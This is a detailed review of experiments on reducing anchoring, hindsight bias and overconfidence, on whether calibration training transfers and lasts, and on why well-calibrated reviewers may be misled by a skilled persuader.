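In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) report one of the few experiments on experienced professionals, conducted in German garages and car dealerships. They studied anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. Earlier researchers had offered prizes for accuracy and warned people about the bias, but neither had worked.

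An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent to the workplaces of sixty mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience, and asked each whether it was worth repairing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000 marks. The experts could inspect the car. Each said whether the suggested price was too high or too low and then gave their own estimate. Before estimating, half of them heard that a friend of the experimenter thought the price was wrong, and had to give reasons against it.

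| Suggested price | Average estimate, no prompt | Average estimate, after arguing against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 marks | 3,130 marks |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 marks | 2,783 marks |

The suggested price changed the average estimate by 1,043 marks without the prompt and by 347 marks with it, a reduction of two thirds.

The prompt clearly reduced bias, but whether it made the experts more accurate depends on which price they had in mind. Before the experiment, an independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. Among experts who heard the high price, the prompt moved the average estimate from inside this range to below it. Among those who heard the low price, it moved the average closer to the range but still left it well below. Both groups' averages moved closer to the dealer's buying price. Measured against the middle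 of the range, 3,900 marks, the high-price group's error more than doubled, from 337 to 770 marks, while the other group's fell from 1,380 to 1,117.

The result is also harder to interpret because the experts learned from the story about the friend that somebody disagreed with the price, and in which direction. Some of them may have adjusted their estimates to this second opinion. Mussweiler and colleagues consider the related possibility that the question made mechanics feel free to contradict a customer. They argue against it partly because the prompt also raised estimates after a low price, and no customer would mind a higher estimate. Each of the four groups had only 15 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

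Their second experiment shows more clearly how the prompt works. Thirty-one students considered whether Chancellor Kohl's chance of re-election was above or below a given number, either 20% or 80%, which the researchers described as random. They then answered a similar question about another politician. Some students listed three arguments that the event would happen, and others listed three arguments that it would not. Listing arguments for the event raised estimates by about half a standard deviation, and listing arguments against it lowered them by about the same amount, whichever number the students had seen. The effect of the random number on their estimates did not change significantly.

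Listing reasons therefore pushes a judgment toward those reasons. This helps when the judgment was wrong in the other direction and does harm when it was right. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if people correct for an influence that isn't there. For the same reason, it would probably make underconfident evaluators, such as the Canadian intelligence analysts, even less sure of judgments that were nearly always right.

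A much larger experiment supports the finding that the prompt reduces anchoring. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, recruited 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom through an online survey service. Each person set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance after seeing either a low or a high number. Before answering, half of them gave two reasons why the number was too low or too high.

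| Task | Gap between low- and high-number groups, no prompt | Gap after giving two reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Email deadline | 20.0 days | 13.8 days |
| Performance rating (0–100) | 18.6 points | 9.8 points |

The prompt reduced the gap by 31% in one task and 47% in the other. It worked best on high performance ratings, which fell from 88 to 82, and least well on low ones, which rose only from 70 to 72. The effect also differed between managers and other employees. After seeing a high number for the email deadline, the other employees shortened their deadlines when they had to give reasons, but managers did not change theirs significantly. On low performance ratings, only the managers responded. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and only about a third of the participants were managers, so the pattern may not replicate.

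Nagtegaal and colleagues told people which way the number was wrong, as the story about the friend had done in the car experiment. An evaluator facing a real argument doesn't usually know in advance which way it is misleading. The study's tasks also had no correct answers, so although a 14-day gap between deadlines is less arbitrary than a 20-day gap, nobody can say that the new deadlines were better.

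Anchoring is well established, but considering the opposite has less support as a remedy. According to a replication atlas, a large project in 2014 replicated the effect described in Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. Nagtegaal and colleagues also reproduced two Italian anchoring experiments before testing the remedy. Their result agrees with the car experiment, but they used different tasks, so it is not a direct replication. There seems to be no large direct replication of the experiments by Koriat, Lord or Mussweiler. The theory behind the car experiment is that considering a number brings to mind facts consistent with it. This theory is also less secure than it was, because other researchers have failed to reproduce one of its key findings.

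### Police officers, lawyers and planners

The results are more mixed when professionals do something closer to their own work. Police investigators who settle on a suspect early tend to look for evidence of guilt and to read ambiguous evidence as incriminating. *Have you considered the opposite?* (Fahsing, Rachlew and May, 2023) reports an experiment with 100 police officers. The researchers prompted some officers to consider the opposite, gave the others no further instructions, and recorded the alternative hypotheses the officers wrote down.

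Fahsing and colleagues call the effect promising, and having other explanations in mind probably is useful for a detective. But listing alternative hypotheses is very close to what the officers were prompted to do. The experiment did not measure whether officers who listed more hypotheses would follow them up or be less likely to charge an innocent person.

Considering the opposite did not help in the study that came closest to testing real predictions. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to state the minimum result they hoped to achieve in a case heading for trial, and how likely they were to achieve it. The researchers later compared these predictions with the outcomes. The lawyers were overconfident, and those who had listed reasons why they might fail were no better calibrated than the rest.

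Perhaps lawyers think about the other side's case anyway, so the prompt added little. They also had a stake in the outcome, which might have led them to dismiss the reasons they wrote down. Either explanation could apply to other experts. A prompt that helps students with trivia questions may give an experienced evaluator nothing new to consider.

The premortem, which was part of Kelly and Mandel's calibration course, is a popular way for teams to consider the opposite. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it for project planning. Before work begins, team members imagine that the project has already failed badly, and each writes down why. Treating failure as a fact may help people look for its causes, and it lets junior members raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

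In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic on a university campus. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the students had started out too confident in it, and a premortem would lower confidence in a good plan as well.

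### Diagnosis and intelligence analysis

In a 1988 study, Arkes and colleagues tested a similar method against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. They gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct tended to exaggerate how likely they would have thought it without being told. Fewer did so if they had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right. The method reduced bias among these specialists, but the study didn't show that they diagnosed patients any better.

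In 2010 Mamede and colleagues found that reviewing the evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy. Dutch trainees in internal medicine diagnosed written cases, some of which resembled a disease they had recently read about but were actually a different one. The more experienced trainees often gave the recent disease as their first answer. The trainees then went back over the cases and listed the findings that supported their diagnosis, those that contradicted it, and those they would expect but did not see. They did the same for alternative diagnoses. This review corrected many of the mistakes.

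Two other trials, both published in 2014, found no benefit. Sherbino and colleagues taught senior medical students about common diagnostic biases and strategies for countering them, including deliberately searching for other explanations. These students made as many errors on test cases as students who had not had the lesson. Norman and colleagues told about 100 trainee doctors to be careful and thorough and a similar number to work quickly. The first group took longer but was no more accurate.

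These results fit the difference that Lord and colleagues found between a general instruction and a specific task. Mamede and colleagues' trainees had to compare one patient's details with those of several diseases, while Sherbino and colleagues' students had to remember a strategy, notice that they needed it, and apply it on their own. But Mamede's study was small, and its cases were designed to cause errors that a second look could correct. Ordinary cases would probably cause fewer such errors.

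Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the Central Intelligence Agency. Analysts write the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The table is meant to stop them from collecting support for the explanation they liked first.

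In a 2019 paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the procedure or not on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers could calculate. Analysts using the procedure often skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In a 2018 paper on probability judgments in the same kind of task, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that the procedure did not improve accuracy. Accuracy improved a great deal when the researchers used a formula to make each analyst's probabilities add up correctly and averaged the probabilities of several analysts.

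The procedure can discard useful evidence. Suppose a satellite photograph would be 90% likely if a country were preparing to attack and 60% likely if it were only holding an exercise. The photograph is consistent with both, so an analyst following the table may ignore it, even though it favours an attack by 3 to 2. Several such clues together could settle the question. An analyst who looks only for contrary evidence can therefore end up less accurate than one who weighs all the evidence.

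### When contrary reasons are hard to find

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) is the best-known warning about considering the opposite. It reports two experiments on hindsight bias, with 56 and 79 students. The students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some did not learn who won. Half of the others were told that the British had won, and half that the Gurkhas had. Most of the students who were told an outcome then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

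The students then estimated how likely the result had been. In the first experiment, they instead estimated the chance of the other side winning, so the table shows 100% minus that figure.

| What students knew and did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No result given | 45% | 48% |
| Result given, no thoughts listed | not tested | 58% |
| Result given, two thoughts requested | 55% | 54% |
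| Result given, ten thoughts requested | 76% | 68% |

Students who had to list ten contrary reasons thought the actual result had been the most likely, although ten reasons should have reduced the bias more than two if only their content mattered. These students also found the task harder, typically rating its difficulty 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for students who listed two. Sanna and colleagues suggest that students took the difficulty of thinking of ways for the other side to win as a sign that there could not be many.

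In the second experiment, students who listed two thoughts were not significantly less biased than students who listed none (54% against 58%), and the first experiment did not make this comparison. The groups had only about 20 people each, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. The experiments are still often cited as evidence that asking for two reasons works, and Nagtegaal and colleagues chose two partly on that basis.

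Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the Hindsight Bias*, reported a similar effect when people listed 12 ways a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have ended differently. The effect disappeared when people attributed the difficulty of listing so many to their own lack of knowledge.

That exception makes sense, because failing to find an objection is good evidence only if one would probably have found it. Suppose half of the arguments a reviewer sees are sound. The reviewer can find a serious objection to 60% of the unsound ones, and mistakenly thinks there is one in 10% of the sound ones. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 50% to

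0.90 / (0.90 + 0.40) = 69%.

A reviewer who could find an objection to only 20% of the unsound arguments should, after finding no objection, be 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or 53%, confident that the argument is sound. If the reviewer becomes much more confident than that after a long search, the search has made them overconfident. This is one reason to consider giving such reviewers an opposing case, perhaps written by an AI system, instead of asking them to imagine one.

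### How reliable is the backfire effect?

There are good reasons to doubt the evidence for the backfire. Lawrence Sanna, lead author of the backfire experiments, resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, months after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn reported odd statistical patterns in Sanna's work (Retraction Watch, *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn*, 2012). Journals later retracted eight of Sanna's papers (Retraction Watch, *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*). One of them was about how easily thoughts about the past come to mind, much the same subject as the backfire experiments.

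Journals retracted some of Sanna's papers, but not the 2002 one. *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on Replication Index, examined nine results from Sanna's remaining papers on this subject, including the backfire experiments. All nine effects were larger than one standard deviation, and far larger than other researchers usually found. Norbert Schwarz, who co-wrote the 2002 paper but was not present when Sanna ran the experiments, replied that he had no reason to think the pattern would not replicate. He pointed out that it agrees with many other studies, and that the size of the effect should vary with the topic and how much people know about it.

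Those other studies are also disputed. The backfire is an example of the ease-of-retrieval effect, which Schwarz and colleagues reported in 1991. In their experiments, people who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six, apparently because 12 were hard to find. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined results from 142 papers and found a moderate effect, even after allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

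Schimmack reanalysed their data in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) and argues that the average effect is close to zero. He found that seven data points, covering fewer than 100 people in total, strongly influenced the original estimate. He also describes Yeager and colleagues' 2019 replication of the assertiveness experiment, which did not find the effect in 1,323 people.

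Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) repeated one of the 1991 experiments with 661 people and ran three related studies. In three of the four studies, people found it harder to recall more examples, but there was no evidence that this changed their confidence or how assertive they thought they were. This is hard to reconcile with Schwarz's defence, because people felt the difficulty that was supposed to cause the effect. Schimmack allows that ease of retrieval may matter for some judgments, such as how well people think they remember an event.

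Thinking about alternatives may increase hindsight bias for another reason. Petrocelli and colleagues (2012) cite three studies in which it did so, one of them co-written by Petrocelli. They explain that imagining how an event could have gone differently often draws attention to what caused it. Someone who thinks "the Gurkhas would have won with more men" has also found a reason to expect the British victory. A single thought like this could increase the bias, no matter how easily it came to mind.

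None of the failed replications tested the use of contrary reasons to reduce overconfidence, so asking for too many could still backfire there. The other experiments show little sign of this. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers improved more when they wrote down every reason they could think of than when they wrote down one. Among the car experts who heard the high price, those who gave more arguments against it tended to make lower estimates, although the link was weak. But these people could stop when they ran out of reasons, while Sanna and colleagues' students had to try for ten and managed only seven to nine on average. An organisation that uses the method can easily avoid the possible harm by not setting a quota.

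## Do the gains carry over to other subjects, and do they last?

Calibration training usually helps people with new questions of the kind they practised on, but less reliably with questions on other subjects. Where a gain has carried over, people may only have learned to state less confidence or to use a rating scale differently. Hardly anyone has checked whether training against overconfidence still works a month later.

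These gaps matter to any organisation that wants to train its reviewers. Quiz questions are convenient for training because they have known answers and suit everyone, but reviewers will spend the months afterwards judging arguments in their own fields.

### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer means improvement on something other than the training material. Suppose an analyst practises giving 90% ranges for the populations of cities. The easiest test of transfer uses new cities. A harder test uses another subject, such as the number of aircraft in a foreign air force. The hardest uses a different task, such as judging whether a report's conclusion is right.

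Most of the feedback experiments tested people only on new questions of the same kind. Stone and Opel's students, for example, trained on one set of artworks and then judged another. Kelly and Mandel's analysts answered two kinds of question about cities, and those who improved more on one did not improve more on the other.

Transfer can also do harm by making people's confidence less accurate in their own field. Suppose people are 80% confident on both a quiz and questions in their field, but are right 65% of the time on the quiz and 85% of the time in their field. Training on the quiz teaches them to lower their confidence by 10 points everywhere. Their overconfidence on the quiz falls from 15 points to 5, but their underconfidence in their field grows from 5 points to 15.

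Even years of practice with prompt feedback may not help outside the practised subject. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. They also cite evidence that broader education can carry over. Graduate students in psychology and medicine, who learn to reason with probabilities, seem to use statistics more when thinking about everyday problems. But that education takes years rather than the hours of a calibration course.

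### From general knowledge to another subject

The most direct test of whether quiz training helps people in their own field is in petroleum engineering, where companies rely on experts' ranges for quantities they cannot measure. For *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) recruited 54 students and recent graduates of an Australian petroleum school. The participants first gave 80% confidence ranges for 30 general-knowledge quantities, such as the number of countries the Nile crosses.

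The researchers used the results to form two groups with similar calibration. They sent each person in one group a graph of their own overconfidence, a comparison with the other participants, and advice to give wider ranges. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

Before the feedback, the trained group's ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was about 60% for general knowledge but only 50% for petroleum engineering. The untrained group's ranges contained the answer about half the time on all three tests.

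The trained group did 8 points better on petroleum engineering than on its own first test, which suggests that nearly half of the improvement carried over. But it did no better on petroleum engineering than the untrained group. The comparison between groups is safer, because the trained group started slightly lower, perhaps by chance, and might have improved somewhat without training. Still, with 25 people in one group and 29 in the other, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also moved two people who failed a short quiz on the feedback into the untrained group, which made the comparison slightly less reliable.

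The weak transfer is surprising, because the petroleum questions had the same format and came soon after the feedback. Giving wider ranges should have been easy to keep up. Babadimas and colleagues think the participants didn't recognise that the skill applied. In research on analogies, people who know how to solve one problem often don't notice that the same solution fits another whose details look different, although a hint can help.

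Perhaps the participants did notice the connection, but thought the lesson was about trivia and that they knew their own subject. The two explanations call for different remedies. People who missed the connection might need only a reminder, and the researchers suggest testing one. People who consider themselves an exception would probably need to see the errors they make in their own field.

Practising on varied tasks may help calibration gains carry over to new ones. In 1961, Adams and Adams trained people on a series of tasks and found that their calibration also improved on a separate task, though less than on the practised ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people on one kind of task and found gains only on similar tasks.

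A lesson about overconfidence can carry over to another subject when people read it immediately before the test. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, showed 96 students a film clip of about three minutes, then gave them 50 general-knowledge questions. Two days later, the students answered 50 questions about the clip. On the first page, some read that they had been overconfident on the general-knowledge test, others read that most people are overconfident, and the rest read nothing about confidence.

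| Message before the test on the film | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 17 |
| Most people are overconfident | 58% | 10 |
| You were overconfident | 54% | 2 |

The messages lowered confidence without changing accuracy or discrimination. The general remark worked nearly as well as the personal one, and the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that the students took both messages as a hint to write lower numbers, as people often seem to do after feedback.

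Bornstein and Zickafoose also report that the messages did not improve the calibration score, which seems odd given how much overconfidence fell. The score may have been too noisy to show an improvement. The students could choose among 16 levels of confidence, so the 50 questions gave only about three answers per level on average, and luck would have strongly affected how many of those were right. The unchanged discrimination is better evidence because measuring it did not require dividing up the answers this way.

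People who were more overconfident about general knowledge also tended to be more overconfident about what they had witnessed, but the correlation was only 0.34 in a first experiment with 117 students and 0.17 in this one. Even at 0.34, overconfidence about general knowledge accounts for only about 12% of the variation in overconfidence about witnessed events. Bornstein and Zickafoose suggest giving eyewitnesses a general-knowledge quiz so that jurors know whose confidence to discount. With correlations this low, the quiz would often mislead jurors about a particular witness, and it would be no better at identifying the overconfident members of a review team.

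The football study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is more encouraging, because its modest gains came from generic training rather than practice with football. But the researchers used matching instead of a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups. Matching sorts people into broad categories by their measured characteristics and compares trained and untrained people within each category. It cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much the students cared about football or about doing well.

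### From one kind of task to another

The boldest claim of transfer comes from *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019), which analysed data from 61 volunteers. They judged which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 75% of the time.

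The volunteers trained for eight sessions of 270 judgments each. One group earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy, and the other group earned points when they could handle harder images. Before and after the training, everyone also took a memory test in which they picked the word or shape they had seen earlier.

The group that received feedback on its confidence became better calibrated, and the other group became slightly worse. The improvement was about as large on the memory test as on the brightness test, even though nobody had received feedback on memory.

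The scoring method shows how this could happen without any gain in self-knowledge. The researchers treated ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as probabilities of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% of being right. Each answer earned 1 minus its Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale, so higher was better. A rating of 2 earned 0.556 for a right answer and 0.889 for a wrong one, and a rating of 3 earned the reverse. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always chooses 2 would average

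0.75 × 0.556 + 0.25 × 0.889 = 0.64.

If the same person always chose 3, they would average

0.75 × 0.889 + 0.25 × 0.556 = 0.81.

Their score rises by a quarter, even though they give every answer the same rating and so can't tell their good answers from their bad ones.

The trained group's confidence rose, mostly in the first training session. Carpenter and colleagues argue that higher confidence cannot fully explain the gains, because discrimination also improved on the brightness task. In their simulations, higher confidence alone worsened scores on their measure of discrimination. But when they analysed confidence and discrimination separately, they could not tell whether either change had carried over to memory.

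Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, think that even the gain in discrimination came from a change in how people used the rating scale. Before training, volunteers would naturally have used a 1 for a pure guess, which has a 50% chance of being right when there are two options. During training, a 1 meant they were sure they had just made a mistake. People are rarely sure of that, so they would mostly have used 3 and 4, and two levels are easier to apply consistently than four. Volunteers also began earning points only when the training sessions started, and rewards alone can raise confidence.

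Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that discrimination jumped between the first and second sessions but did not improve significantly after that, as it should have if learning were gradual. They then repeated the training, this time awarding points from the first session onward and using a scale that always ran from 50% to 100%. Discrimination did not improve, and the data favoured no effect over a training effect by about six to one.

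However, the repeat's analysis included only 18 of the 69 people who completed the first session, because of dropouts, technical faults and exclusions. The researchers compared these 18 with the original study's control group instead of recruiting a new one. They also began with somewhat better discrimination, which may have left less room to improve.

Rouy and colleagues tested discrimination, so their result does not overturn the finding that better calibration carried over to memory. However, the result makes it more likely that people carried over a way of using the scale. They acknowledge that this can be useful when people must share their confidence to reach a joint decision. A review team might well benefit if everyone meant the same thing by a rating of 3, but that would not help anyone notice which arguments are unsound.

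Feedback on whether each answer was right seems to carry over even less. In Haddara and Rahnev (2022), *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, 443 volunteers judged whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os, and about half of them were told after each judgment whether they were right. They then judged, without feedback, whether a similar grid had more red or more blue circles.

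On the letters, people who received feedback had a better sense of how accurate they were. The more accurate among them tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.27), while accuracy and confidence were unrelated among people without feedback (0.01). On the colours, the correlation was close to zero in both groups. People had presumably learned from the feedback how well they did with letters, which was little help in judging how well they would do with colours. Feedback did not improve discrimination, even in a second experiment with 3,500 judgments over seven days.

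People in this study received feedback on single answers, so the study does not directly test the training that Carpenter and colleagues used. But it shows how narrow the benefit of feedback can be. The two tasks differed only in what people had to count, whereas a reviewer may judge a statistical argument one day and a security argument the next.

### A training game and a decision about a race

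Training in considering alternative explanations may carry over further, because it teaches a procedure that people can use on any subject. Morewedge and colleagues tested teaching it with a computer game, which took about an hour, and with a video, which took about half an hour. Their first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), thinking oneself less biased than others, and blaming people's behaviour on their character instead of their situation. The second covered three other biases, including anchoring.

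In the game, players made decisions meant to bring out each bias. After each level they saw how biased they had been, learned ways to avoid the bias, and practised. The video explained the biases and the remedies but gave no feedback or practice. A summary by City, University of London gives the average reductions in bias.

| Experiment and training | Reduction straight after training | Reduction at follow-up |
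|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 25% | 19% |

The follow-up came 8 weeks after training in the first experiment and 12 weeks after in the second. About three quarters of the game's initial effect remained, which is impressive for a single session. Morewedge and colleagues also found less bias on types of problem that the training had not covered, and they describe the benefit as general. But the tests covered the same biases the game and video had taught, and measured bias rather than calibration or the ability to recognise a sound argument.

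Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) later tested whether the first game affected a decision that students had no reason to connect with it. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes the experiment, which involved 290 graduate students in business and related subjects. Some students played the game up to 52 days before working on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, while others worked on the case before playing.

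In the case, a racing team whose engines have been failing has to decide whether to enter a race. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the story and the possible winnings encourage people to race, but an objective look at the data should show that the engine will almost certainly fail. Students who had already played the game were 19% less likely to choose to race, and their written explanations contained fewer arguments for racing.

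This study is the best evidence that debiasing training can change a decision on another kind of task weeks later. The training schedule determined who played the game before the case, so the groups may have differed in other ways. However, the result held up when the researchers adjusted for age, grades, work experience and test scores.

A bigger problem is that the one right answer in the case is not to race. An article on PsyPost presents the result as evidence that training does not make people overcorrect, since trained students chose the best option more often. But students who had just become more doubtful of any proposal would also have chosen it. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have needed a second case in which the proposal looked risky but was sound. A reviewer who rejects more bad arguments after training may also be rejecting more good ones.

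Korteling and colleagues raise a similar doubt. They suspect that the students learned only to look for contrary evidence when someone gives them a hypothesis. That could still be valuable to reviewers, whose job is largely to assess other people's hypotheses. The study's 19% figure compares how often the two groups made the wrong choice, and does not measure how many students the training affected. Korteling and colleagues misread it when they play down the result by saying that only about 19% of the students showed transfer.

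### How long do the gains last?

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that measured the effect of debiasing at least two weeks after training, or on real behaviour outside the training setting. Only 12 of the 52 articles they screened qualified. All 12 measured how long the effect lasted, but only the racing study also met their standard for transfer. Eleven of the 12 tested games or videos, and these mostly dealt with the same six biases.

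Most of these studies found that people were still less biased after 8 to 12 weeks. Taking the test more than once may account for part of this. In one experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, people who watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than just after watching it. The training games reduced bias more than that, so practice with the test cannot explain the whole effect. But studies without an untrained group, including the one by Morewedge and colleagues, probably overstate how much the training achieved.

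A delayed test can also change which method looks best. In a second experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, two games beat a training video at first, but after 12 weeks no game did. In a study by Clegg and colleagues, playing a game twice was no better than playing it once on an immediate test, but it was better 12 weeks later. An organisation that tested its staff only on the day of a course could therefore choose the wrong course.

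Only one of the 12 studies in the review included overconfidence. Aczel and colleagues trained 154 people either by describing various biases and remedies or by helping them see the similarities between situations in which a bias occurs. Four weeks later, neither method had significantly reduced overconfidence or any other single bias. Training with similarities did improve a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring how common something is. One null result is weak evidence that training against overconfidence wears off, but no comparable study in the review found a lasting benefit.

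Korteling and colleagues may have missed some relevant work because they searched for terms such as "debiasing" or "bias mitigation", and researchers who study calibration often use neither. But the calibration studies also seldom waited long to test people after training. Bornstein and Zickafoose's students read the message about overconfidence just before the test, and Carpenter and colleagues required a gap of only one day between the last training session and the final test.

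The petroleum study provides weak, indirect evidence that the benefits fade. Of its 54 participants, 31 had previously taken a course that taught calibration, yet they were about as overconfident as the others at the start of the study. Nobody had measured how much the earlier course helped at the time, so it may never have worked. The forecasting tournament results are more encouraging. The Good Judgment Project's trained forecasters stayed ahead of untrained ones over each tournament year, although they could return to the course material and kept practising.

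A newer review suggests that field tests are still rare. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) covers 100 experiments on ways to reduce bias, published between 1986 and 2022. Thirty-two tested ways to change how people think, such as training and feedback, and only five of those took place in the field. Another 62 tested changes to how a choice was presented, and 22 of those were field experiments. Researchers can fairly easily compare two versions of a form in a working organisation, but to test training they have to take staff away from their work and then find decisions with known right answers.

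Korteling and colleagues would like to see follow-ups of at least a year, which none of the 12 studies they reviewed had. The table below lists the main tests, starting with those closest to the training material. The delay is the time between the end of training and the test.

| Study | Trained task | Tested task | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babadimas and colleagues | General-knowledge ranges | New general-knowledge ranges | Little or none | Share of ranges containing the answer rose from 42% to about 60% |
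| Aczel and colleagues | Recognising biases | Similar questions on biases | 4 weeks | No significant improvement in overconfidence |
| Morewedge and colleagues | Game or video about biases | Questions on the same biases | 8 or 12 weeks | Bias 19 to 35% lower than before training |
| Haddara and Rahnev | Comparing numbers of letters | Comparing numbers of colours | None | Better match between confidence and accuracy did not carry over |
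| Babadimas and colleagues | General-knowledge ranges | Petroleum engineering ranges | Little or none | No better than the untrained group |
| Bornstein and Zickafoose | General-knowledge questions | Memory of a film clip | None | Less overconfidence, same discrimination |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Generic calibration exercises | Football forecasts | Within an 11-week tournament | Modest gains in calibration and accuracy |
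| Carpenter and colleagues | Judging brightness | Recognising words and shapes | At least 1 day | Better calibration, unclear effect on discrimination |
| Rouy and colleagues | Judging brightness, with a consistent scale | Judging brightness; recognising words and shapes | At least 1 day | No gain in discrimination |
| Sellier and colleagues | Game about biases | Business case about a race | Up to 52 days | 19% less likely to make the wrong choice |

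## Why might training that works on ordinary questions fail against a skilled persuader?

People who take calibration courses practise on questions that nobody chose in order to mislead them. A quiz writer may include hard questions, but has no stake in which answers people believe. A persuader, by contrast, wants the reviewer to accept a conclusion whether or not it is true, and will offer whichever arguments that reviewer is likely to find convincing.

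A reviewer who is well calibrated on ordinary arguments can therefore be far too confident when judging a skilled persuader's arguments, like the rational person in Dorst's rigged test. The main reply is that reviewers don't have to spot the flaws in each argument if they know how often arguments from that source turn out to be sound. Both sides rely mostly on simple probability and on experiments designed for other purposes, although recent experiments with AI systems test parts of the question directly.

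### How a persuader changes the right level of confidence

Suppose a reviewer reads one argument for each of 200 claims, of which 100 are true. When nobody is trying to mislead the reviewer, the arguments seem convincing for 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones. A reviewer who is 80% confident in each of those 100 claims is perfectly calibrated on them.

A persuader then finds ways to make false claims sound better, and the arguments for 60 of the 100 false claims now seem convincing. Of the 140 convincing arguments, 80 support true claims, so the right confidence is 80/140, or 57%. The reviewer still reasons as well as before, and a convincing argument feels the same.

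The persuader may also argue for true claims. Even if the arguments seemed convincing for 95 of the 100 true claims, only 95 of the 155 claims with convincing arguments would be true, so the right confidence would rise only to 61%.

The table shows the average Brier score on convincing arguments, using the 0-to-1 scale, for three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | No persuader | With a persuader |
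|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.297 |
| 70% | 0.170 | 0.261 |
| 57% | 0.212 | 0.245 |

A course that lowered the reviewer's confidence from 80% to 70% would worsen their score by 0.01 on honest arguments and improve it by 0.036 on the persuader's. The course would be worth taking if more than about 22% of the convincing arguments came from the persuader. It would also make the reviewer more likely to keep checking, a benefit the score doesn't measure.

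However, lower confidence does not help the reviewer tell the 60 convincing falsehoods from the 80 convincing truths. Across all 200 claims, including those with unconvincing arguments, discrimination falls from 0.09 to 0.012. If the reviewer keeps assigning 80% to claims with convincing arguments and 20% to the rest, their score worsens from 0.16 to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Perfect recalibration would improve it only to 0.238. In this example, better calibration can undo about a third of the damage, and undoing the rest would require a new way to tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

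### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they use it. In a kind learning environment, the two match apart from random differences, and people get plenty of accurate feedback. In a wicked one, the two differ systematically, often because feedback is misleading or missing.

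One of their examples is a personnel manager who has learned from experience how well a test predicts job performance. The local university then lowers its admission standards, and highly qualified graduates stop applying. The manager doesn't realise this and keeps relying on what they learned from earlier applicants. A reviewer facing a persuader is in a similar position, because what they know was accurate for the earlier mix of arguments, but the mix has changed.

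The university did not lower its standards to fool the manager, but a persuader can study what reviewers trust and supply it. If reviewers have learned that sound arguments usually cite their sources and admit some uncertainty, the persuader will do both. Hogarth and colleagues do not examine changing environments in detail, but they point out that people can cope with a change they could have foreseen from experience, such as the seasons. A persuader has good reason to change tactics in ways that reviewers could not foresee.

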